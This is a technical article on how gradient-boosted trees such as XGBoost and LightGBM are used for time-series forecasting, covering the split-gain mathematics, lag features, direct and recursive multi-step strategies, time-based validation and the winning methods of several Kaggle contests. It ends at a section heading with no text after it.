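# Gradient-boosted trees in time-series forecasting competitions, and why they have done well

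## How boosted trees are made to forecast a time series

Gradient-boosted trees are a machine-learning method that predicts a number by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. A decision tree puts each case through a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether a product sold more than seven units a week ago, and gives the same output to all cases that reach the same end node, or leaf. The method works on a table of rows and columns and has no built-in treatment of time. A forecaster therefore first has to turn a time series, such as the daily sales of one product in one shop, into a table, and a good share of the skill lies in doing this well.

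Forecasting contests give every entrant the same historical data and score the forecasts on values the organisers withhold. The best-known academic ones are the M competitions of Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon. Many commercial ones run on Kaggle, a website where companies post a prediction problem and typically offer a cash prize. Boosted trees have often finished near the top. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reported strong results for them across six Kaggle contests. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the winners of both tracks of M5, the 2020 M competition on Walmart sales, relied on boosted trees.

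Most of the boosted trees in this history come from two open-source libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM. Chen and Guestrin (2016) reviewed the 29 winning solutions of all kinds published on Kaggle's blog in 2015 and found that 17 used XGBoost, eight of them with no other kind of model. Microsoft's LightGBM followed in 2017 and became the favourite in M5. Both libraries use the same procedure.

### Adding one tree at a time

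Training starts by predicting the same constant for every row. For squared error, the obvious choice is the mean of the known values. According to its *Intercept* page, XGBoost has estimated this constant from the data automatically since version 2.0.

A loss function then measures how bad the current prediction $\hat{y}_i$ is for each row $i$, given the true value $y_i$. For every row the program computes the gradient $g_i$, the slope of the loss as $\hat{y}_i$ changes, and the second derivative $h_i$, the rate at which that slope changes. If the loss is squared error in the form $\frac{1}{2}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$, then $g_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$ and $h_i = 1$, so the gradient is the residual (true value minus prediction) with its sign reversed. Other losses give other values of $g$ and $h$, but the rest of the procedure stays the same, so the same software can also train on Tweedie loss, which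 suits sales data with many zeros and a few very large values.

Next the program grows a tree. Suppose a group of rows ends up in one leaf, and the leaf will add a value $w$ to all their predictions. Let $G$ be the sum of $g_i$ over those rows and $H$ the sum of $h_i$. Chen and Guestrin approximate the resulting change in the loss by $Gw + \frac{1}{2}Hw^2$ and add a penalty $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ on large leaf values, where $\lambda$ (lambda) is a constant that the user picks. The total is a parabola in $w$, and its lowest point is at

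$$w = -\frac{G}{H + \lambda}.$$

At that point the loss has fallen by $S(G, H) = \frac{1}{2}G^2/(H+\lambda)$, and this quantity also determines where to cut. If a cut divides the rows of a node into a left group with sums $G_L$ and $H_L$ and a right group with sums $G_R$ and $H_R$, the gain from the cut is

$$\text{gain} = S(G_L, H_L) + S(G_R, H_R) - S(G_L + G_R,\; H_L + H_R) - \gamma.$$

The first two terms measure how much the groups reduce the loss as separate leaves, the third measures how much they would reduce it as a single leaf, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a fixed penalty for the extra leaf. The program computes the gain for the candidate cuts on every column, makes the cut with the largest gain and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. When the tree is complete, the program multiplies each leaf value by the learning rate $\eta$ (eta), a fraction, adds the result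 to the predictions and computes new gradients for the next tree.

Suppose sales on three days are 2, 4 and 12, and the only input column holds the sales seven days earlier, which were 3, 5 and 10. A past value used as an input is called a lag feature, or lag. The starting prediction is the mean, 6, so the residuals are −4, −2 and +6 and the gradients are 4, 2 and −6. Both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are zero in this example. Only two cuts are possible. A cut between 3 and 5 isolates the first day, and its gain is ½(16 + 8) = 12. A cut between 5 and 10 keeps the first two days together, with $G = 6$ and $H = 2$, and leaves the third day alone, with $G = -6$ and $H = 1$. Its gain is ½(18 + 36) = 27, which is larger, so the program makes this cut. The leaf values are −6/2 = −3 and 6/1 = +6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions move from 6, 6 and 6 to 5.7, 5.7 and 6.6.

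The step is deliberately small. If each tree may make only one cut, the next ten trees repeat the first tree's cut and bring the predictions to 3.94, 3.94 and 10.12. The twelfth tree switches to the other cut, because separating the 2 from the 4 now reduces the loss more than moving 10.12 towards 12 does. Given enough trees, the predictions converge on 2, 4 and 12. On real data, such a perfect fit would mostly be memorised noise, or overfitting, which $\lambda$ helps to limit. At $\lambda = 1$, the default in XGBoost, the first tree's leaf values would be −2 and +3. The value of the leaf with one day shrinks by half, and that of the leaf with two days by a third.

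In the example, a day with a lag of 50 falls in the same leaf as the day with a lag of 10, in this tree and in every later one, so it gets the same forecast. Standard boosted trees therefore cannot extend a trend beyond the levels in their training data. *Gradient Boosting on Trees for Time Series Forecasting* (Wideł, 2026), a practitioner's checklist, recommends training on the change from one period to the next and then adding the predicted changes to the last known value. Trees are also poorly suited to representing a linear dependence on recent values, which matters most in small samples. For this reason, *LGB+* (2026), a method for macroeconomic forecasting, has a linear term compete with a tree at every boosting step.

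### Bins, and the order in which a tree grows

Searching for cuts takes most of the computing time. XGBoost's original exact method sorts each column and evaluates a cut between every pair of neighbouring values, which can mean millions of cuts per column. The histogram method first groups each column's values into a limited number of bins, 256 by default in current versions of XGBoost. At each node, it adds up $g$ and $h$ within each bin in one pass over the rows, then evaluates the gain only at the borders between bins. It can skip the pass over the rows for one child in every pair by subtracting the sibling's histogram from the parent's, as LightGBM's *Features* page describes.

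The drawback is that a cut can fall only on a bin border, so if the best threshold for a lag lies inside a bin, the tree has to use the nearest border instead. The loss of accuracy seems small. In Chen and Guestrin's test on ten million rows of particle-physics data, candidate cuts at evenly spaced percentiles of a column matched the accuracy of the exact search, provided there were enough of them.

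Early XGBoost and LightGBM differed mainly in the order in which they grew trees. XGBoost's exact method grows a tree level by level, splitting every node at one depth before it moves to the next. LightGBM grows leaf by leaf, splitting whichever leaf has the largest gain, regardless of depth. Suppose the first cut separates December from the other months, and December still has large errors while the rest of the year is nearly flat. A level-by-level tree splits both groups next, while a leaf-by-leaf tree may make its next several splits within December. For the same number of leaves, leaf-by-leaf growth tends to reach a lower training loss, but it overfits more easily when data are scarce, as LightGBM's developers warn. The difference has since narrowed. XGBoost now uses histograms by default, and its *Tree Methods* page lists both growth orders as options for them, although level by level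 remains the standard setting.

Ke, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *LightGBM*, timed XGBoost and LightGBM on five large data sets. On a table of insurance claims with 12 million rows, one boosting round took 10.85 seconds with exact XGBoost, 2.63 with XGBoost's histograms and 0.28 with LightGBM, at almost identical accuracy. Most of LightGBM's lead there came from two further tricks, without which it took 6.07 seconds. Row sampling keeps every row with a large gradient and a random sample of the others, which get extra weight to make up for the missing rows. Feature bundling merges columns that are almost never non-zero in the same row, such as a separate 0/1 column for each holiday, into one. The tricks helped most on tables full of zeros; on a dense table of web-search data, they made training only 1.6 times faster. All five data sets were classification or ranking problems, so these results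 are no evidence on forecast accuracy. Faster training still helps in a contest, because entrants can try many more ideas before the deadline.

### Four settings

Four settings most affect how closely a model follows its training data. The leaf count (`num_leaves` in LightGBM) is the maximum number of leaves in one tree. The minimum data per leaf (`min_data_in_leaf`) is the fewest rows a leaf may contain. The learning rate is the $\eta$ above, and the number of trees is the number of boosting rounds. The defaults on LightGBM's *Parameters* page are 31 leaves, 20 rows, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 trees. XGBoost instead limits the depth of a tree, by default to six levels, which allows up to 64 leaves. Its default learning rate is 0.3.

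A level-by-level tree with 32 leaves is five levels deep, but a leaf-by-leaf tree of the same size can grow much deeper along one branch and end up fitting a handful of rows. LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning* guide therefore recommends keeping the leaf count well below the maximum that the depth would permit. Where a level-by-level tree does well at depth 7, a leaf-by-leaf tree with 127 leaves may overfit, and 70 or 80 leaves may give better accuracy. For large data sets, the guide suggests a minimum of hundreds or thousands of rows per leaf, far above the default.

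A lower learning rate needs more trees to reach similar predictions. In the example with three days, eleven trees at a learning rate of 0.01 bring the predictions to 5.69, 5.69 and 6.63, about where a single tree at 0.1 had put them. Using smaller steps and more trees usually improves the forecast but always takes longer. Wideł recommends tuning everything else first, then dividing the learning rate by about five and letting early stopping find the number of trees. Early stopping ends training once the error on held-out data has not improved for a given number of rounds. The held-out set needs to resemble the real forecasting task, which takes some care with time series.

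### From a series to a table

The usual layout has one row for each series on each day. The last column holds the value to predict, and the other columns hold whatever might help to predict it. Here are four rows with invented numbers:

| Series | Day | Weekday | Price | Sales 7 days earlier | Mean of previous 7 days | Sales (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, shop 1 | 1 June | Monday | 1.10 | 10 | 9.0 | 12 |
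| Milk, shop 1 | 2 June | Tuesday | 1.10 | 8 | 9.3 | 7 |
| Milk, shop 1 | 8 June | Monday | 0.95 | 12 | 9.6 | 15 |
| Soap, shop 2 | 1 June | Monday | 2.40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The 12 units of milk on 1 June are the target in the first row and come back as an input in the third, a week later. In this way each row carries a piece of the past along with it, and the order of the rows no longer matters: the program could shuffle the table and, apart from any random sampling, grow the same trees. (CatBoost, a third library, does use the order of rows in one part of its training.)

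The mean of the previous seven days is a rolling statistic, a summary over a window that moves with the date. Price is a covariate, an input other than the series' own past. According to Januschowski and colleagues, the top M5 entrants built mostly standard columns: lags, averages over time or over groups of products, calendar columns and reworked prices, such as a price given as a percentage instead of an amount. For holidays, Wideł prefers the number of days until and since the holiday to a plain flag, because sales often climb for several days before it.

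These columns need little preparation for trees. A cut depends only on the order of the values, so it makes no difference whether sales are in units or in thousands, whereas neural networks are often sensitive to such scaling. Missing values also cause few problems. The first week of a series has no sales from seven days earlier, and XGBoost leaves those cells empty. At each cut it tries sending all the rows with a missing value left, then right, and keeps the direction with the larger gain.

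Trees are not robust to columns that contain information from the future. If the seven-day mean for 1 June includes 1 June itself, it reveals part of the answer, and the model does very well in training but fails in use. This is called target leakage, and shifting the series by one day before computing any rolling statistic prevents it. Covariates carry a similar risk. A retailer sets its own prices and promotions and may know them weeks ahead, but nobody knows on 31 May what the weather will be on 20 June, so a model trained on actual weather will need data that does not yet exist when the forecast is made.

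### Twenty-eight days ahead

The table above includes lags that will be missing for much of the forecast. Suppose that on the evening of 31 May a forecaster must predict sales for each day from 1 to 28 June, a forecast horizon of 28 days, as in M5. The previous day's sales are known for 1 June but not for 2 June, because 1 June has not happened yet. Sales from seven days earlier are known up to 7 June and missing from 8 June on. Only lags of 28 days or more are available for all 28 days. In general, a forecast $h$ days ahead can use a lag of $k$ days only if $k$ is at least $h$. Because every lag is known in the training data, a model trained on the table will rely heavily on the previous day's sales, but that column will be empty on 27 of the 28 forecast days.

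Direct forecasting restricts the inputs to what will really be available. The simplest version is one model with no lag shorter than 28 days. It is easy to run, but its forecast for 1 June ignores everything that happened from 5 to 31 May. The fuller version trains a separate model for each day ahead, so that the model for day $h$ can use every lag from $h$ upwards:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = f_h(y_T, y_{T-1}, \ldots, y_{T-w+1}), \qquad h = 1, \ldots, H,$$

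where $T$ is the last day with known sales, $w$ is the number of past days in use and $H$ is the horizon. That means 28 models for a month of daily forecasts. A forecaster can also settle in between, with one model per week and lags of at least 7, 14, 21 and 28 days respectively.

Recursive forecasting needs only one model, which predicts a single day ahead. It forecasts 1 June from true sales, writes the result into the table as if it were a true value, forecasts 2 June from that, and continues to the end of the month:

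$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = f(y_T, y_{T-1}, \ldots), \qquad \hat{y}_{T+2} = f(\hat{y}_{T+1}, y_T, \ldots).$$

From 8 June the seven-day mean consists entirely of the model's own forecasts.

An error in the forecast for 1 June enters the inputs for 2 June, and errors can build up this way. Wideł describes a subtler problem, the shift from training on actual values to predicting from predictions. For example, a product with intermittent demand may sell nothing on most days and one unit now and then. Its true lags are whole numbers, nearly all 0 or 1, while its forecasts are averages such as 0.3. Once those forecasts fill the lag columns, the trees receive values that never occurred in training and sort them with thresholds learned from whole numbers.

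Direct forecasting avoids both problems, but *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) notes that it takes $H$ times as long to train as the recursive strategy and treats the horizons as independent. Because the forecast for 9 June isn't tied to the one for 8 June, forecasts can jump from day to day, which is awkward for anyone who orders stock from them. Wideł considers separate models impractical beyond about 26 steps and leans towards the recursive approach for long-range planning. *Multi-Horizon Explainable Queue Forecasting and Resource-Aware Decision Support for Intelligent Border Control* (2026) instead trains separate LightGBM models for each horizon to forecast waiting times and queue lengths, partly because recursive errors can accumulate and partly because the pattern that matters 15 minutes ahead may differ from the one that matters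 120 minutes ahead.

*Stratify* (2024) formally defines two hybrid strategies. DirRec trains a model for each day ahead and gives each one the forecasts for the earlier days as inputs. Rectify makes a recursive forecast first, then trains a direct model for each horizon on the remaining errors, which is rather like one extra round of boosting. No strategy is best for every problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, recommends choosing the strategy by testing, as with the rest of model selection.

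### One model for many series

The milk and soap rows sit in the same table because most contest entrants train one model on many series at once. This is called a global model, and the practice is also called cross-learning. The older approach in forecasting is to train a separate local model for each series, using only that series' own past.

The global approach appeals for boosted trees because it gives them many more rows to learn from. In the Rossmann contest, a 2015 Kaggle competition on a drugstore chain's daily sales, each of the 1,115 shops had 942 days of history. With LightGBM's default settings, a full tree has 31 leaves of at least 20 rows each, so it needs at least 620 rows, two thirds of what a local model for one shop would have. Pooling the shops gives about a million rows. A pattern such as the rise before Christmas, which occurs only two or three times in each shop's history,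 then appears in over a thousand versions.

Pooling also helps with series that have little history. Januschowski and colleagues write that before Amazon switched to neural networks, it used random forests (another way of combining many decision trees) to forecast demand for products with little or no sales history. This was possible because a global model also learns from related products, whereas a local model would have had little or nothing to train on.

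The shared model can still treat series differently. A column identifying the shop or product lets a tree separate groups of shops, and a series' own recent average, given as a lag or rolling statistic, shows whether it sells in ones or in thousands. With a squared-error loss, however, errors on a product that sells 5,000 a day far outweigh errors on one that sells three, so the trees split mainly to fit the large sellers. Wideł suggests either taking the logarithm of sales before training or giving the rows of small series more weight. The right choice depends on how the contest scores the forecasts, because if big sellers dominate the score, a model that concentrates on them will do best.

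### Testing on the recent past

Machine-learning practitioners commonly estimate a model's error by k-fold cross-validation. They divide the rows at random into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth. With a time series, this underestimates the forecast error. A random split can put 13 and 15 June in the training rows and 14 June in the test rows, so the model can interpolate between days it has already seen, and the lags in later training rows contain the values it is supposed to predict.

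Time-based validation imitates the real task instead. To prepare a forecast for June, the forecaster trains on data up to 3 May, predicts 4 to 31 May, and compares the predictions with the actual values. Validation has to use the same strategy for the horizon as the real forecast. A recursive model must run through the 28 days on its own forecasts, because if the validation table supplies the true lags, the test measures one-day-ahead accuracy and gives little information about day 28. Because one month may be unusual, Wideł recommends moving the cutoff back and forth to validate on several windows, and leaving the last window untouched until a final test. If a shop's data reach the forecaster a week late, a one-week gap should separate the end of training from the start of each window.

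Many M5 participants stressed the importance of validation, and Januschowski and colleagues remark that data scientists outside forecasting seem to understand its time-series form less well. On Kaggle, entrants can submit repeatedly and see a score each time on a public leaderboard, so they may be tempted to keep any change that raises that score. The final ranking uses separate data that entrants have not seen, so an entrant who has tuned to the public score may drop a long way.

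## Kaggle forecasting contests from 2014 to 2018: from statistical methods to boosted trees

Boosted trees played no part in the winning entries of Walmart's two sales contests on Kaggle in 2014 and 2015, but they helped win three of the next four contests reviewed in *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021), the journal version of a 2020 review. Bojer and Meldgaard traced the change by reading what top-25 entrants had written about their methods on Kaggle's forums. The review covers six of the nine forecasting contests they found, leaving out two early ones that already had academic write-ups and a third, set by a Mexican bakery company, in which no series had more than seven observations.

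To check that the winners' results were worth studying, the two reviewers compared them with simple forecasts. A naive forecast repeats the last known value, and a seasonal naive forecast repeats the last known season, usually a week for daily data. The last two columns of the table divide the errors of the winner and the fiftieth-placed entrant by the error of the more accurate simple forecast, so 0.26 means that the winner's error was about a quarter as large.

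| Contest | What to forecast | Series | Horizon | Winning method | Best place for boosted trees | 1st place, relative error | 50th place, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales (2014) | Weekly sales of a department in a shop | 3,331 | 1–39 weeks | Exponential smoothing and other statistical models | 10th, in an ensemble | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart Stormy Weather (2015) | Daily units of a product in a shop | 255 | 1–7 days | Smoothed baseline plus linear regression | 3rd | 0.70 | 0.75 |
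| Rossmann (2015) | Daily sales of a shop | 1,115 | 1–48 days | XGBoost | 1st | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Wikipedia (2017) | Daily views of a page | about 145,000 | 12–42 days | Recurrent neural networks | 2nd, in an ensemble | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | Daily units of a product in a shop | about 210,000 | 1–16 days | LightGBM and neural networks | 1st, in an ensemble | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recruit Restaurant (2018) | Daily visitors to a restaurant | 821 | 1–39 days | LightGBM, XGBoost and neural networks | 1st, in an ensemble | 0.73 | 0.75 |

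The contests used five different error measures, so the ratios are only roughly comparable between contests, though they are more informative within one. At Favorita the fiftieth entrant did almost as well as the winner, while at Walmart Store Sales the fiftieth improved on the simple forecast by less than half as much as the winner. Bojer and Meldgaard think chance could explain the order of the top 25 at Favorita, Recruit and Stormy Weather, where the scores were close. In the other three contests the winner was more than 2.5% ahead of the runner-up.

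### Walmart, 2014 and 2015

The 2014 contest provided 143 weeks of sales from 45 shops. Its scoring weighted errors in weeks with a major holiday five times as heavily as errors in other weeks. Each series contained a given holiday only two or three times, so the main difficulty was estimating holiday and seasonal patterns from very little data.

Ecosyste.ms' directory entry for the code repository *Walmart_competition_code* attributes the winning code to David Thaler. Bojer's blog series *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions* (2019) describes the method. For each department, Thaler arranged the sales in a matrix with one row per week and one column per shop. Singular value decomposition rewrites such a matrix as a sum of patterns over time, each weighted by shop. He rebuilt the matrix from the 10 to 15 strongest of the 45 patterns, which removed much of the variation peculiar to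 a single shop. He then split each cleaned series into a seasonal part and a remainder, forecast the remainder with exponential smoothing (an average of past values that gives older values less weight), and added the seasonal part back. This model alone would have won, and averaging it with several others improved the score further.

The winning models were statistical, but they already worked like global models in that they used data from other shops to estimate each shop's seasonal pattern. Some holidays fall in a different week each year, so all of the top eight entrants manually shifted the data to line them up. The third-placed entrant did little more than take a weighted average of the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjust it for growth and warm days, and he finished only 4% behind the winner.

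An entry that combined boosted trees with linear regression came tenth, and one that used only trees came sixteenth. XGBoost came out only after the contest, which partly explains these results. Bojer suggests two more reasons: the extra columns, such as fuel prices and unemployment, held little information, and entrants had not prepared the data in a way that let a model learn across departments of very different sizes.

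Walmart's second contest asked for the sales of 111 products in 44 shops in the three days before and after extreme weather. The organisers had removed these windows from the data but left the days on both sides, so entrants were filling gaps more than they were forecasting. The winner estimated a smooth baseline for each series from the date alone. He then trained one linear regression on all series to explain the deviations from the baseline, using weekdays, holidays, the days around Black Friday and weather thresholds. An XGBoost ensemble came third, the method's first appearance in these contests. Weather data improved the predictions very little, even though entrants had the actual weather and not a forecast.

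### Rossmann, 2015: the first win for XGBoost

The German drugstore chain Rossmann gave entrants its shops' sales history, data on promotions, holidays and closures, and some facts about each shop. Jacobusse (2015), the winner, describes his approach in *Winning Model Documentation*. All his final forecasts came from XGBoost, and he spent nearly all his effort on the input columns, which fell into three main groups.

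One group of features described the recent level of sales. For every row, Jacobusse summarized the same shop's sales over the preceding quarter, half-year, year and two years. Plain averages varied widely, and he traced most of the variation to the day of the week, promotions and holidays. He therefore split the history by these variables before summarizing it, so a row for a Monday with a promotion could include the shop's median sales on earlier Mondays with promotions. He used means, medians, harmonic means and measures of spread, though the measures of spread made overfitting easy.

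Another group of features counted the days before, into or after an event, such as the two-week promotion cycle, the summer holidays, a refurbishment of the shop or the opening of a competitor nearby. Sales changed in the weeks before a refurbishment, for example, and a counter let the trees learn that pattern from all the shops that had been refurbished.

The last group of features described trends. For each shop, Jacobusse fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to the last quarter of data and again to the last year. The inputs were the day number, the weekday and promotions. He extended these fits into the six-week forecast period and gave the results to XGBoost as features.

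XGBoost overfitted when Jacobusse put all his candidate columns in one model. He held out the last six weeks of data and first picked combinations of columns by hand. He then trained more than 500 models on random selections of columns and scored every pair of these models on the held-out weeks. He put the columns of the best models into one combined model and kept it along with two of the handpicked models. He was surprised that choosing among more than 100,000 pairs on a single six-week window did not lead to overfitting.

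The test period ran through August into September, so when he forecast September, he lacked the August sales needed for his recent averages. He trained separate "month ahead" models whose columns left out the latest month, and used them only for September. This is direct forecasting with two horizons instead of 48. These models were almost as accurate as the ones with the latest data, so he concluded that Rossmann's sales were fairly stationary, meaning their level and pattern changed little over time.

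Jacobusse also trained on the logarithm of sales and then multiplied all forecasts by 0.995. The contest used squared percentage errors, which make an error count for more when true sales are low. If a shop is equally likely to sell 90 or 110, a model trained on logarithms would forecast about 99.5, but the expected squared percentage error is lowest at about 98.0, or 0.985 times as much. Another entrant had derived the same factor on the forum. Jacobusse chose 0.995 because it did best on his held-out weeks and on the public leaderboard. He later regretted this, since his final error would have been well below 0.10 with 0.985.

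Most of his individual models had an error of about 0.105, and the ensemble improved on the best of them by around 5%. Much simpler methods also did well. Bojer and Meldgaard report that the winner was 31% better than a forecast that just looked up the median sales for the same shop, weekday, year and promotion status. Given the ratio of 0.26 in the table, the lookup's error must have been more than 60% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Rossmann's promotions followed a two-week cycle, so a forecast that repeats the last known week will get many promotion days wrong. Much of the winner's advantage in the table therefore comes from a weak benchmark, and XGBoost's own contribution is closer to the 31%.

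The third-place entry was the first neural network to do well in these contests. The best entry built on conventional time-series models came 26th. It made forecasts for each shop with exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a standard family of linear models based on a series' own past. It then trained a global XGBoost model on the errors. The winner beat it by 11%.

### Why trees cannot extend a trend

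Jacobusse added the trend columns because no standard tree model can extend a trend beyond its training data. Suppose a shop sells 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 units in months 1 to 6, and the only input is the number of the month. A tree with cuts at 2.5 and 4.5 has three leaves, with average sales of 15, 35 and 55. Months 7, 8 and 20 all fall in the last leaf, so the forecast for each is 55.

Adding trees helps with the past only. The full model is

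$$F(x) = b + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(x),$$

where $b$ is the starting constant, $\eta$ the learning rate and $w_m(x)$ the value of the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $m$. Every cut lies between two months in the training data, so no tree has a cut beyond 5.5. For any later month each $w_m(x)$ is fixed, and so is their sum. With enough trees the forecast settles at 60, and if sales go on rising to 70, 80 and 90, the errors are 10, 20 and 30. A straight line fitted to the same six points makes no error.

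Replacing the month number with the previous month's sales does not solve the problem. The largest lag in training is 50, and sales in the following month were 60. In month 7 the lag is 60, which falls in the same leaf as 50, so the forecast is 60. A recursive model feeds that forecast back in and predicts 60 for every later month.

Forecasters have several remedies, and each one has a price.

**Differencing** means training the model on changes instead of levels. All the monthly changes here are 10, so the model predicts 10 each time and forecasts 70, 80 and 90. The forecast for month 9 is the last value plus three predicted changes, so their errors add up. A direct model avoids this by predicting the whole change over three months. Differencing also amplifies noise. If the noise in each month is independent, the noise in the change between two months has twice the variance of the noise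 in one. For a product with intermittent demand, daily changes are almost pure noise. If sales grow by a constant percentage, the changes keep growing too, so it is better to take logarithms first.

Detrending means fitting a line to the series, training the trees on what remains and adding the line back to their forecasts. The result depends on the trend continuing. If growth stops after month 6, the forecasts of 70, 80 and 90 are too high by 10, 20 and 30. These errors are as large as the plain tree's would have been if growth had continued. A penalty on the slope, as in ridge regression, reduces this risk. A cruder method averages the trees' forecasts with those of a linear model, which gives 65 for month 7 and recovers half of the growth the trees miss.

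**Scaling per series** makes the model predict sales as a multiple of the series' own recent average. In months 4, 5 and 6 the shop sold 2.0, 1.67 and 1.5 times its average of the previous three months. The last leaf holds 1.5 and the average of months 4 to 6 is 50, so the forecast for month 7 is 75. This is slightly too high, but closer to 70 than an unscaled tree's forecast of 60, because the average rises with the series even though the leaf value stays fixed. Scaling also lets a global model learn from large and small series together, which is why Bojer thought it might have made machine learning work in the first Walmart contest.

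Each leaf of a tree can hold a small linear formula instead of a constant. A leaf covering months 4 to 6 would contain the rule "ten times the month number" and forecast 70, 80 and 90 for months 7 to 9. LightGBM offers this as an option (`linear_tree`), in which each leaf's formula uses only the numerical columns that the tree split on along the path to that leaf. Unlike a constant leaf, a linear one can produce an extreme forecast when an input is unusual, such as a lag inflated by a one-day sale.

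Training on many series also eases the problem. Even with the trend column, Jacobusse's trees could not predict outside the range of values in training, but that range came from 1,115 shops. If a growing shop's trend column rose above its own past sales, the shop could still fall into leaves that the trees had learned from larger shops, so the limit would affect only the very largest shops.

Trees extrapolate trends poorly, but this mattered little in these contests because most of the series had weak trends. Bojer and Meldgaard measured the strength of trend in every series and found it much weaker in most of the Kaggle data than in M3 and M4, the two M competitions before M5. About 95% of the series in M3 and M4 are monthly, quarterly or yearly. The Kaggle series are daily or weekly, and most of the forecasts reach only a few weeks ahead, over which a typical trend changes sales less than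 a promotion or a weekend does. The results of these contests are therefore weak evidence of how well trees forecast quarterly or yearly series.

### Wikipedia, 2017: a win for neural networks

Entrants in the Wikipedia contest forecast daily views of about 145,000 pages, and neural networks took six of the top eight places. The winner, Artur Suilin, published his code with an explanation, *How it works* (Suilin, 2018). He used a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one day at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. One part of the network read the page's history, and a second part produced the forecast day by day, using each prediction as an input for the next. This is recursive forecasting, but the network also forecast this way during training, so it learned to avoid extreme early predictions, which would spoil all the later ones.

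Suilin used few inputs: past views, the day of the week, the country, site and type of traffic given in the page's address, the page's typical popularity, and how strongly its views repeated from year to year and quarter to quarter. He scaled each series to the same mean and spread. The network tended to lose information from hundreds of days earlier, so he first built a complex mechanism for looking back at distant days. Simply adding the views from a quarter, half a year and a year before as inputs worked slightly better. These lag features are the standard input for trees, and they improved the network even though it could in principle find such patterns itself.

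Results varied a lot between training runs and even between steps of one run. To reduce this variation, Suilin trained three networks from different random starting points, saved each at ten moments late in training and averaged the 30 sets of forecasts. An automatic search over the network's settings found many configurations with about the same accuracy, which led him to suspect that noise in the data limited the score more than the network's design did.

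To explain the neural networks' success, Bojer and Meldgaard point to the size of the data set, about 140 million daily values, and its lack of useful covariates such as prices, promotions or bookings. They speculate that the strength of boosted trees lies in modelling such outside information, so the trees had little to use in this contest. One contest is not enough to confirm this. Trees were also part of the second-placed ensemble, and the eighth-placed entrant came within about 6% of the winner without machine learning. That entrant used Kalman filters (a classical method that updates an estimate with each new observation) for the regular pages and medians of moving medians for the noisy ones.

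### Corporación Favorita, 2018: one model per day

Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, asked entrants to forecast unit sales for the next 16 days, for up to 3,901 products in 54 shops. Entrants had 1,684 days of sales history and data on promotions, holidays and oil prices. The winning ensemble had four parts: LightGBM models, one for each of the 16 days; simple neural networks built the same way; a single LightGBM model for all days; and a neural network design that had come sixth in the Wikipedia contest.

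In *Corporación Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum, an entrant reconstructs how the published code builds its table. Each row describes one product in one shop as of a single date, such as 4 July 2017. The input columns summarise what is known that evening, such as average sales over the previous 14, 30 and 40 days and the number of promotions planned for the next 14. Sixteen target columns hold the sales of 5 to 20 July. The code repeats this for other dates and stacks the rows. It then trains a separate model to predict each target column, using the same inputs for all of them.

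This is the fuller version of direct forecasting, with 16 models so that each can learn how much weight to give the same inputs for its own day. Sales over the last few days, for example, are more useful for predicting tomorrow's sales than for predicting sales more than a week ahead. The method requires 16 rounds of training, which LightGBM's speed made practical. One forum member who had worked through the code still could not see why the winner had trained separate models. In the Recruit contest, the eleventh-placed entrant trained one model per week, and some other top entrants did not use separate models at all. Bojer and Meldgaard infer that the gain from separate models may be small.

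The winner also discarded most of the data. More than four years were available, but his models trained on only one, three or five months of recent rows because older rows made the validation score worse. LenzDu's *5th Place Solution of Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting* describes a similar choice, with training targets only from January to early July 2017. The input columns could still include earlier sales, so a row from early January used sales from 2016. Bojer and Meldgaard give two possible reasons why this worked even though the models never trained on a complete year: sales had a trend, so older rows reflected a different level, and the yearly cycle matters little over a 16-day horizon. For trees, dropping old rows also partly corrects for trends, since fewer leaves average over sales levels that no longer apply.

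The test period began on Wednesday 16 August, but the last 16 known days began on a Monday. Both entrants validated on 26 July to 10 August, the latest 16-day period of known data that also began on a Wednesday, so that the first model predicted a Wednesday in both validation and the test. The validation period also included the end of a month, when, as one forum member noted, shoppers may spend differently.

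One participant in *Corporación Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting* trained a random forest on the winner's columns and ranked them by how much they reduced the error. Sums and averages of the previous 14 days accounted for about 77% of the total reduction, and those of the previous 30 and 40 days for another 17%. Upcoming promotions accounted for less than 1%. The ranking is rough, because the participant never got good forecasts out of these columns, and promotions may still have been useful. The recent average provides most of the achievable accuracy, and since the entrants near the top all had that column, they could only differ in how much they improved on it.

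The contest doesn't settle whether trees or neural networks were better. Each of LenzDu's three models, one using LightGBM and two using neural networks, would have finished in the top 1% alone. The second- and fourth-placed entries used only neural networks, while the highest-placed entry known to have used only trees, among those that have been described, came seventeenth.

### Recruit Restaurant, 2018: trees on a small data set

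Recruit, a Japanese company that sells booking software, asked for forecasts of daily visitor numbers at 821 restaurants. The data set was less than a hundredth the size of Favorita's and covered only 478 days, but it included reservations. The four-person winning team averaged forecasts from LightGBM, XGBoost and simple neural networks, all with rolling statistics and lagged reservations as inputs. Entries that used only trees came seventh, eighth and tenth. The more elaborate networks from the Wikipedia and Favorita contests finished about 2% behind the winner, perhaps because they had too little data. In the best entries, networks mainly added variety to an ensemble.

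The test period included Golden Week, a run of Japanese public holidays that occurred only once in the training data. Some entrants relabelled each holiday as a Saturday, the day before as a Friday and the day after as a Monday, so that the model could use what it had learned from dozens of ordinary weekends. Several later found that this had improved their scores considerably, although the winners did not do it. As with the shifted holidays at Walmart, entrants used their knowledge of the calendar to supply what the model could not learn from a single example.

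Classical methods stayed close here too. A Kalman filter finished 33rd, just 2.4% behind the winner.

### Which data suit trees

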